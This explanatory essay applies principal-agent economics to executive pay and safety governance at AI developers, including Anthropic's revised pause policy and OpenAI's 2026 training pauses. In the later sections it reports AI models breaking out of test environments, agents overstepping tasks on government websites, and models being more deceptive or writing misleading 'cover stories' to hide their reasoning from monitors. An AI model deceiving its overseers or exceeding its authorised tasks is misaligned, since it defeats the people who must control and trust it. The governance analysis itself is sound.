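Incentive pay appeals to investors because it might work without anyone watching. If a rushed grader check would eventually cost the head of research $1 million, he has a reason to prevent it himself. The board still needs an observable basis for deciding when to take the $1 million away.

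### Paying for evidence of effort

Holmström (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that when a principal can't see an agent's effort, basing the contract on any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Accident insurance illustrates this. Suppose careful drivers crash less often, but care makes no difference to how bad a crash is. A crash is then evidence of carelessness, but the size of the repair bill adds no further evidence. The driver should therefore pay a fixed amount towards any claim, and the insurer should pay the rest, however large.

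Something similar may be true of AI. Careful staff can make a model less likely to break out of its test environment, but the damage it does afterwards may depend on whose servers it reaches. If so, an executive should lose the same bonus for a harmless breakout as for a damaging one. A board would find that rule hard to stick to, because few people are angry about a harmless breakout.

The principle says which measures to use but not how much pay should depend on them. The standard answer comes from a simple model, which Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains. An executive receives a salary plus a share of a measured result, which depends partly on his effort and partly on luck. The best share is:

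bonus share = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²)

- r is his risk aversion, or how much extra pay he demands for bearing risk.
- c is how quickly the personal cost of effort rises as he does more.
- σ² is the noise in the measurement, meaning the variance that comes from luck and error.

A larger bonus share makes the executive work harder, but it also makes his pay depend more on luck, so he wants a higher salary to compensate. The best share is therefore smaller when the performance measure is noisier. Suppose his risk aversion, r, is 2, and c, which measures how quickly extra effort becomes harder for him, is 1. The best share is then about 0.67 if the noise has a variance of 0.25, and about 0.05 if the variance is 10.

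If one unit in the model is $1 million, an executive with a share of 0.67 produces about $440,000 more than his effort costs him. When the noise is 0.25, the risk he bears costs him about $110,000, so the scheme is worthwhile. When the noise is 10, the same share imposes a risk that costs him $4.4 million, ten times the net gain from his effort. The company then does better to cut the share to 0.05 and accept that he will make very little effort. Safety is much closer to this noisy case than revenue, which can usually be measured fairly precisely.

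### When only one task shows up in the numbers

Paying an executive for one task affects the effort they put into their other tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The teachers may put more effort into the basic skills on the test and less into encouraging curiosity, which the test does not measure.

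A hypothetical manager at an AI company works 50 hours a week. Each hour he spends launching products adds $10,000 to revenue. Each of the first 20 hours he spends checking training runs prevents an average of $20,000 in later losses, but nobody measures this. On a flat salary, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he does as the company asks and spends 30 hours on launches and 20 on checks.

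The company then offers him 5% of the revenue. An hour on launches now earns him $500, and an hour of checking earns him nothing, so he starts working 60 hours a week, all on launches.

| | Flat salary | 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on launches | 30 | 60 |
| Hours on checks | 20 | 0 |
| Weekly revenue | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Losses prevented | $400,000 | 0 |
| Bonus | 0 | $30,000 |
| Total for the company | $700,000 | $570,000 |

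Revenue doubles, so the bonus looks like a success, but the company is $130,000 a week worse off. The losses may not appear for years, and people may never connect them with the missing checks.

Holmström and Milgrom prove that when a job has two tasks and an essential one can't be measured, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the company can measure the other task well and the worker doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant. The reason is that a builder in a hurry would save time on the parts of the job that the owner can't judge. Similarly, a bonus for releasing a model on schedule could lead executives to save time on safety work that the board can't judge.

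The company could also pay the manager for safety checks. But if an hour of either task is equally tiring, he will do only the one that pays better, so the two rates have to match. His pay then varies with the noise in both measures. With noise of 0.25 in revenue and 10 in safety, the best rate for both is about 0.05, compared with 0.67 for revenue alone.

People who are paid for a number also learn to raise it without doing the work. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling extra products and measured their performance daily. Some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. If an AI developer paid its researchers for benchmark scores, they might train the model on tasks very similar to the benchmark.

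### Paying for disasters that don't happen

A board might try to avoid these problems by paying executives a bonus for each year without a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 0.1% under a careful executive and 0.2% under a careless one. A $1 million bonus is then worth $999,000 on average to the careful executive and $998,000 to the careless one. The difference is only $1,000 a year, so almost any inconvenience from being careful would outweigh it.

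The board could threaten a penalty instead. If being careful takes time and trouble that the executive values at $100,000, the penalty after a catastrophe would have to reach $100 million to make care worthwhile for him. Few employees have that much money, and a company ruined by the catastrophe may no longer exist to collect it.

In some economic models, an enormous penalty for a terrible result works almost perfectly, because such a result is overwhelming evidence that the agent was lazy. Holmström calls the best-known of these models extremely unrealistic. Such a penalty fails here because a catastrophe only doubles the odds that the executive was careless, so a careful executive could easily receive it too.

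Smaller incidents are more common and so provide more evidence, but the executives who would lose money influence how many incidents the company finds. If Anthropic's executives lost $1 million for every incident, ordering a search like the company's search of 481 million transcripts could be very expensive for them, while a company that didn't search would pay its executives in full. A bonus for finding incidents would avoid this, but it could reward staff for exaggerating minor ones.

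Counting minor incidents can also mislead an honest company. In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, an oil rig that BP had hired from Transocean, killed eleven workers and caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The next year Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and its executives received bonuses partly on that basis. After public criticism, they gave the safety part of their bonuses to a memorial fund. Transocean's measures relied on incident rates, which mostly reflect ordinary injuries and are a poor guide to the chance that a well will explode.

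Holmström thinks that pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive was probably one cause of the spill. Successful exploration was easy to measure, and repairing a backup system slightly late seemed to carry hardly any risk, so it was easy to put exploration ahead of timely repairs.

### Bankers with a lot to lose

The usual alternative to paying executives bonuses for particular tasks is to pay them in shares, because the share price should eventually reflect everything they do. The 2008 financial crisis tested this approach at banks whose chief executives owned a lot of stock.

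Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. They calculated how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain or lose in 2006 as the bank's share price moved, then compared this with the bank's performance in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if owning shares made executives careful. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's stake was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower.

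These executives had much to lose in a crash. The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his annual pay. Stulz (2012) lists the largest holdings, which included $1,062 million for James Cayne of Bear Stearns and $911.5 million for Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that the chief executives in their sample sold off their holdings before the crisis. They conclude that these executives probably took risks they expected to benefit shareholders, and then lost heavily when the shareholders did.

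The study can't show that large shareholdings caused the losses. Chief executives' stakes were worth most at banks whose share prices had risen most, and those banks may already have been taking the most risk. But the study doesn't support the idea that a large shareholding would have kept a bank safe.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputes the view that the collapse of Bear Stearns and Lehman ruined their executives. From 2000 to 2008, the top five executives at each firm received a combined $491 million in cash bonuses and sold shares for $1,966 million, an average of $246 million each, according to a summary of the paper's figures in The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009). They lost a fortune in the collapse but were still very rich. An executive who can sell shares during the good years may reasonably accept a higher chance of disaster later.

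Bhagat and Bolton (2011) compare these two accounts and mostly agree with Bebchuk and his colleagues. They recommend that senior bankers receive only shares and options that they can't sell or exercise until two to four years after they leave.

Making executives hold their shares for longer would help if they knew about the danger and planned to sell before it arrived. If they didn't see it coming, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz believe, a longer holding period would only have increased their losses. AI developers face both possibilities, and unforeseen danger is harder to deal with because their tests are unreliable.

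### Bonuses for good causes

Many boards already tie part of an executive's pay to goals other than profit. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined the use of environmental, social and governance goals in chief executives' pay at companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms. About half used such goals. In almost every case, it was difficult or impossible for outsiders to tell whether the goals gave the chief executive a useful incentive or just raised their pay.

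They also found that the goals usually covered only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, such as workforce diversity. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, such goals could leave people outside the company worse off overall if executives neglected whatever the goals left out. An AI company that paid its executives to reduce offensive chatbot replies might end up spending less on preventing its models from hacking.

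Microsoft's policy of tying executive pay to cybersecurity is probably the closest example to paying executives for AI safety. After state-backed Chinese and Russian hackers broke into the company's systems, its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their work on cybersecurity. The board's pay committee judges that work, so executives can't earn the money just by improving one number.

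Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year because of the breaches, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly in stock, so the cut was about 7% of what he received. The cut may have mattered more as a public admission of responsibility than as a financial penalty. Security is also easier to judge than AI safety, because attackers test it constantly and victims often discover breaches.

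### What AI executives are paid for

No frontier developer appears to have publicly tied its executives' pay to a measure of AI safety. The publicly known pay conditions mostly reward executives for staying at the company, taking it public or raising its value.

*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, the only founders Anthropic counts as executive officers, each had a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Each also received about 1.4 million stock options and 2.9 million restricted stock units during 2026. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share if certain conditions are met. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026), the Amodeis' units depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on its completing its IPO.

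The IPO condition gave the two most senior people at Anthropic a financial reason to avoid anything that might have delayed the share sale, including a serious safety problem. That reason was probably weak compared with the shares they already owned. A one-cent fall in Anthropic's share price costs each founder about $2.4 million, more than a year's salary at the new rate. The restricted units were worth about $244 million at the offer price, a little over 1% of a founder's stake. Even if the board made all of these units depend on safety, the share price would still affect the founders' wealth far more.

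SpaceX gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before its June IPO. Both awards depend on the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Gerut puts their potential worth at $650 billion to $700 billion. An award that pays nothing below a target can encourage gambling. Suppose a cautious plan has a 5% chance of reaching the target, while a reckless one has a 15% chance of reaching it and a 30% chance of ruining the company. An executive who considered only the award would choose the reckless plan, because it is three times as likely to pay out. Musk's existing shares should restrain him, because he would lose most of his fortune if SpaceX failed.

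Sam Altman is unusual among these chief executives in that he received no shares in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, that may be a good arrangement for someone who has to weigh revenue against safety. But he had investments in other companies that did business with OpenAI, and a chief executive may also want growth for influence or fame.

### The 80% pledge

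Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledges aren't legally binding, but some of the giving has started. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds (accounts for charitable giving). He no longer owns these shares but still votes them.

A founder who gives away shares personally loses less when the company is cautious. In the earlier example, a delay costing $5 billion cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point at a company worth $1,000 billion. Suppose each founder owns about 1.4% of that company.

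| | Keeps all the shares | Gives away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the founder's stake | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Founder's share of the cost of delay | $70 million | $14 million |
| Value to the founder of the lower risk | $14 million | $2.8 million |
| Net cost of delay to the founder | $56 million | $11.2 million |

The delay costs the founder money in both columns, because owning any number of shares gives him the same interests as other investors. But suppose he would pay $30 million of his own money to spare the public that risk. He would then reject the delay if he kept all his shares, but accept it if he had given most of them away. A founder who didn't care about the public would reject it either way.

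This assumes that he stops caring about the shares once they belong to a charity. If he hopes they will pay for curing diseases, the delay still harms something he values, and the pledge may change very little. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake raises the same problem.

The founders have sold few of their shares so far. According to Anthropic's (2026) pricing announcement, existing shareholders supplied 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the main part of its offering. Even if all of these came from the founders, the founders would have sold only 1.4% of their holdings. They look more like the bankers Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied, who still held their shares when the crisis came, than like executives who were cashing out.

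### Employees and trustees

Engineers make more of the safety-relevant decisions than executives do, and many also own shares. Their stake in future profits is one thing that can cause a company to drift from its mission. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic worries sudden wealth could weaken its staff's commitment, while competition for talent has pushed some base salaries above $400,000.

A safety researcher with that salary might also own $10 million of company stock. If a $5 billion delay lowers the share price by 0.5%, recommending the delay costs her $50,000, or an eighth of her salary. Many people would accept that loss to prevent a disaster. The money might influence her more when the evidence is unclear and her colleagues, who would also lose money, think she is overreacting.

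How employees sell their shares also affects their incentives. Before the IPO, Anthropic was considering requiring all rank-and-file staff to sell through prearranged trading plans to prevent insider trading, according to AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Such a plan would also stop an engineer who knew about a skipped check from selling everything before the news came out, giving him slightly more reason to get the check done. But regular sales would steadily reduce the amount he had at risk.

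The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage. Nobody can measure how well a trustee has protected humanity, so a bonus would have to reward something else, and trustees would shift their attention to that. But a fixed wage also gives trustees no financial reason to spend a weekend reading a dull technical report, so the arrangement depends on choosing people who would read it anyway.

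### Paying later, and taking pay back

Some evidence of carelessness takes years to appear. Holmström points out that pay should therefore depend on information that arrives later, and thinks executives may still receive their shares too soon.

Suppose that skipping a safety check is worth $3 million to an executive because the model launches earlier, but he will lose a $10 million bonus if the company finds out before it pays him. If the chance of discovery is 20% within one year and 60% within five, he expects to lose $2 million if the company delays the bonus by one year and $6 million if it delays it by five. Only the five-year delay deters him, because the expected loss is then larger than the $3 million gain.

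Deferring bonuses works much less well for rare disasters. An unsafe model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has just under a 10% chance of causing one within ten years. Even an executive who knew the model was unsafe would expect to lose less than $1 million of his $10 million bonus.

Deferred pay makes executives more cautious if it is in cash rather than shares. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of doubling the company's value or destroying it. An executive who is waiting for $10 million of shares breaks even on average. One who is waiting for a fixed $10 million in cash, which the company can pay only if it survives, gains nothing if the gamble succeeds and loses it all if the gamble fails, an average loss of $5 million. Deferred cash on this scale would have little effect, however, on a founder with $20 billion of stock.

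A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already paid out. A company listed in the United States must take back bonuses from executives if it corrects its accounts and the original figures had inflated those bonuses. A rushed grader check doesn't lead a company to correct its accounts, and the rule doesn't cover shares that executives receive just for staying, so a developer would have to write its own clawback for safety failures.

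A clause that lets the board take back pay could deter hidden action if it named specific conduct, such as launching a model without a required review or concealing a failed test. Boards do sometimes use this power. After its false-accounts scandal, Wells Fargo cancelled or recovered about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay. Investigators could count the false accounts in that case, but an AI model might cause harm even after every check went as planned. Taking back the executive's bonus would then punish him for a danger that nobody had recognised, and it might discourage his successor from looking hard for problems.

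A company can also misuse the threat of reclaiming pay to silence former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. Former employees were among the few people outside the company who knew how it tested its models, and some of them stood to lose millions by talking about it.

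### Paying for the check itself

An executive's bonus could depend on whether staff carried out the required checks. This follows from the informativeness principle, because a record of completed checks is much better evidence of care than a year without a catastrophe. In the earlier example, an auditor had about a 95% chance of noticing that staff had skipped 5% of their grader reviews. An executive with a $1 million bonus tied to these checks would expect to lose about $950,000 by letting staff skip those reviews, compared with $1,000 if the bonus depended on avoiding a catastrophe.

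A bonus for completing safety checks may lead managers to focus on the checks and neglect other risks. A manager who earned $1 million for completing 2,000 reviews would have little incentive to support an engineer who wanted to investigate a problem that wasn't on the list. Such a bonus should therefore be modest, and it suits routine work better than the search for new dangers.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another. Sales staff could earn commission while safety researchers receive a flat salary. A developer can separate out the work of a team that runs evaluations before release. Separating tasks is harder during training, because the engineer who builds a grader is often the person best able to find its flaws.

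Safety staff on a flat salary still gain when the share price rises if they also hold $10 million of stock. The company could instead pay them in cash, or in shares of a fund that owns a little of every large company and so would lose more from a catastrophe than from a delay. But researchers paid this way would have missed the 41% rise in Anthropic's shares, from $58.90 in the private sale in the spring to $83 at the IPO, and might have moved to another team or company.

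Removing a bad incentive is often easier than designing a good one. Sharma warns that a safety team may end up arguing with people whose targets depend on the launch. If the head of research would lose his annual bonus because of a delay, the board can stop tying the bonus to the launch date without having to measure safety.

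## What happened when safety and commercial interest collided?

The people who knew most about a safety problem rarely had the final say over it, and outside investors usually heard about it afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes accepted delays for safety between 2023 and 2026. But most of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed it, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as competition made the promise harder to keep.

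### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors backed the decision: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outside directors. A nonprofit controlled the business, so no investor could vote the directors out. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

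By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever signed it too. Altman was back within five days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that most of the directors who had fired him then left, and that their replacements came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

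OpenAI's board had formal authority without real authority. The staff got their way because the company was worth very little without them, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model the better-informed side gets its way.

The free-rider problem that keeps small shareholders from acting together hardly affected the staff. Suppose an employee owned $2 million of shares that would become worthless if the company collapsed, and her signature raised the chance of saving it by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing would be worth $2,000 to her and take a minute. Threatening to resign normally carries some risk, but Microsoft's offer removed most of it, which made the threat believable.

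Later testimony suggests that the directors had trouble finding out what was going on. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who later signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

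Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* that Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner was able to check this without understanding the model, by asking for the paperwork, and found approval for only one.

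The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and the decision to dismiss him did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The review found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

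The dispute was only partly about safety. The summary also came from a board that owed its position to Altman's return. But even if every product so far has been safe, a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it.

It isn't clear whether a better-prepared board would have won. If the directors had investigated first, warned Microsoft and explained the decision to employees, more of them might have accepted it. But if employees mainly wanted to protect their shares, an explanation would have changed few minds. Either way, investors had billions of dollars at stake in a decision they did not know about and could not vote on.

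### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Anthropic tried to settle some of its hardest decisions in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards a model needed at each level of danger. The company promised to pause if its models improved faster than it could build the safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with a weaker one.

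| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold back | when its own safeguards fell short of the level its policy required | when it believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |
| Competitors' behaviour | relevant only in an exception | part of the main test |
| Stricter safeguards | conditions for going ahead | partly recommendations for the whole industry |
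| What it would publish | reports on particular models | regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |

From 2024, the old promise had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk. But the main rule still depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, while the new one depends on how Anthropic ranks itself against its competitors, which outsiders will find much harder to check.

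Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not imposed rules on everyone, and some of the security its highest levels called for was probably beyond what one company could achieve alone.

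These are serious reasons. In the earlier example of a $5 billion delay, society gained $6 billion if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, but lost $2.8 billion if a competitor released a similar model anyway. A rigid promise would have required the delay in both cases. It could also have given staff a reason to call a worrying test result inconclusive, because admitting the danger would have stopped the company's work.

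However, a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the business, so a company that drops it because competitors are catching up is dropping it in the situation it was meant for. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

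Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Two of the managers bound by the promise therefore drafted its replacement. The Trust could give its opinion but could not veto the change. If it disliked the change, it could choose different directors later, but it gave no public sign of objecting.

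Investors had no vote on the policy. Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation less than two weeks earlier, so its newest shareholders bought in while the old promise was in force. Some may have known that the promise was about to change, and many would probably have welcomed the change. By May, investors valued the company at $965 billion. Dropping the promise didn't stop Anthropic from raising money, but revenue was growing so fast that the valuation is very weak evidence of what investors thought of the policy.

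In the same week that Anthropic's managers weakened one commitment, they gave up revenue to keep another. They refused the US government's demand to let agencies use the company's models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic lost federal business as a result. An investor would have had trouble predicting both decisions from the managers' shareholdings.

### OpenAI pauses, releases and pauses again

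OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will stop work for safety reasons, but they are hard to interpret because so much else was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | slowed development of its Astra model | the public had known about the Hugging Face break-in for three weeks |
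| 18 August | announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | a senator had threatened action eight days earlier |
| Early September | began releasing GPT-6 Astra | computing capacity was running short |
| 20 September to 1 October | paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | reports were emerging about its agents' behaviour on government websites |
| Late September | withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down |
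| November | released GPT-6.2 Astra | the company was preparing for an IPO |

The first slowdown began with OpenAI's own tests. The company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that Astra had played no part in the break-in. The company's framework covers development at the Critical level, so a bad result could delay training as well as the launch. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

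The August pause went further, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. Some of this research had resumed under tighter controls by the time of the announcement. OpenAI did not say when the slowdown had started or when it would end, so investors could not work out how much time the company had given up.

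One of the new rules deals with a mistake from June, when staff traced an alert to the agents' message board but let the evaluation continue. Previously, somebody had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a possible breach is a false alarm, the activity has to pause.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, only weeks after it announced the August pause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. The dates alone can't show whether OpenAI released Astra because the protections were good enough, as a safety process should require, or had already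 fixed the launch date and allowed itself a few weeks of extra work.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the decision to begin the second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond what anyone had asked of them. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September and gives a different reason, that a research model had gained limited internet access. If OpenAI's dates are right, its most important training had been paused for several days before outsiders heard about it.

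OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. An auditor could test both measures without knowing the models' reasoning.

The most informative decision was probably OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October but delayed it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No outsider had seen these results, so OpenAI could have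 released the model and described them more gently.

The explanation came from management, which leaves open whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had any part in the decision.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with alignment scores similar to those of GPT-6 Astra. How strongly its passing scores indicate safety depends on how it relates to the model that OpenAI withheld. In the earlier worked example, a model that passed a good test had a 4.5% chance of being unsafe, but one that failed the test and then passed a repeat had a 36% chance. The lower figure is the better guide if GPT-6.2 Astra is a substantially different model, and the higher one is if OpenAI mostly trained away the behaviour that the tests had caught. Investors can't tell which figure applies unless they know what changed between the withheld model and GPT-6.2 Astra.

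OpenAI may also have had reasons besides safety for slowing down. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and TechSpot asks how much his threat influenced the August announcement. Another possible reason is a shortage of computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra.

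A pause in training costs less when computing is scarce, because the freed computers can serve paying customers. If a two-week pause cost $1 billion in delayed products but freed computers that could earn $600 million, its net cost would be $400 million. There is no evidence that OpenAI made this calculation, and the new monitoring itself uses a lot of computing. But in this example, an outsider who counted the full $1 billion would overestimate how much OpenAI gave up for safety.

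The news accounts of the pauses mention lawmakers, rivals and outside researchers, but not investors. OpenAI was still private, so it had no public share price that could fall. Its managers seem to have made these decisions without needing investors' approval.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the time the second pause ended. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

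OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave separate accounts of what had happened:

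- Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason he heard, which nobody put in writing, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received this access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
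- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak and colleagues added in their letter to the Safety and Security Committee that the company had been improvising its rules for outside investigations, because no such incident had happened before.

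Both sides could be partly right. A company that holds dangerous models and valuable secrets needs strict confidentiality rules, and working on safety doesn't excuse anyone from following them. But if the rules were unclear, the company could enforce them in good faith and still frighten employees who work with outside evaluators. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was a reasonable penalty.

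The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or severely restrict its work with METR. But METR was among the evaluators that signed agreements with the company in November, so the work did not end. The terms were narrower than Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

A committee that meets part-time relies on people who see problems every day and are willing to report them. Suppose 20 employees know about a flaw. If each has an independent 30% chance of raising it with the board, the board is almost certain to hear about it. If the dismissals make people cautious and each person's chance falls to 5%, the board still has a 64% chance of hearing. But if only three people know about the flaw, the same change cuts the board's chance from 66% to 14%. Fear is therefore most damaging when very few people know about a problem, such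 as a rushed grader check.

Even honest managers can't fully replace these reports. A head of safety who summarises the week for the board has to leave most things out, and someone more junior may be the only person who knows that one of the omissions is important.

A board can protect this channel without managing staff itself. In many companies, for example, the chief executive can't remove the head of internal audit without the consent of the board's audit committee. OpenAI's committee could ask for a similar say over dismissals of senior safety staff, or interview everyone who leaves a safety team. The researchers asked only for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would also help the company, since a breach is easier to punish fairly when everyone knows the rule.

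### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, four days after Anthropic completed its IPO, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover stories" for the people and programs monitoring them.

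Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another debate was over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew about the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

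Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are in companies that together employ thousands of people. Korbak and his colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which is stronger evidence. But an employee could sign a petition about the industry's speed without thinking a particular model is too dangerous to release. The anonymous reports are more credible because many employees own stock, so a story that frightened investors could cost them money.

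Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at the IPO could have known about the general worry. The company warned in its prospectus that it might lose the ability to measure how aligned its models were, and in September its alignment lead had written publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But these investors could not see the test results behind the doubts of employees who held the same stock.

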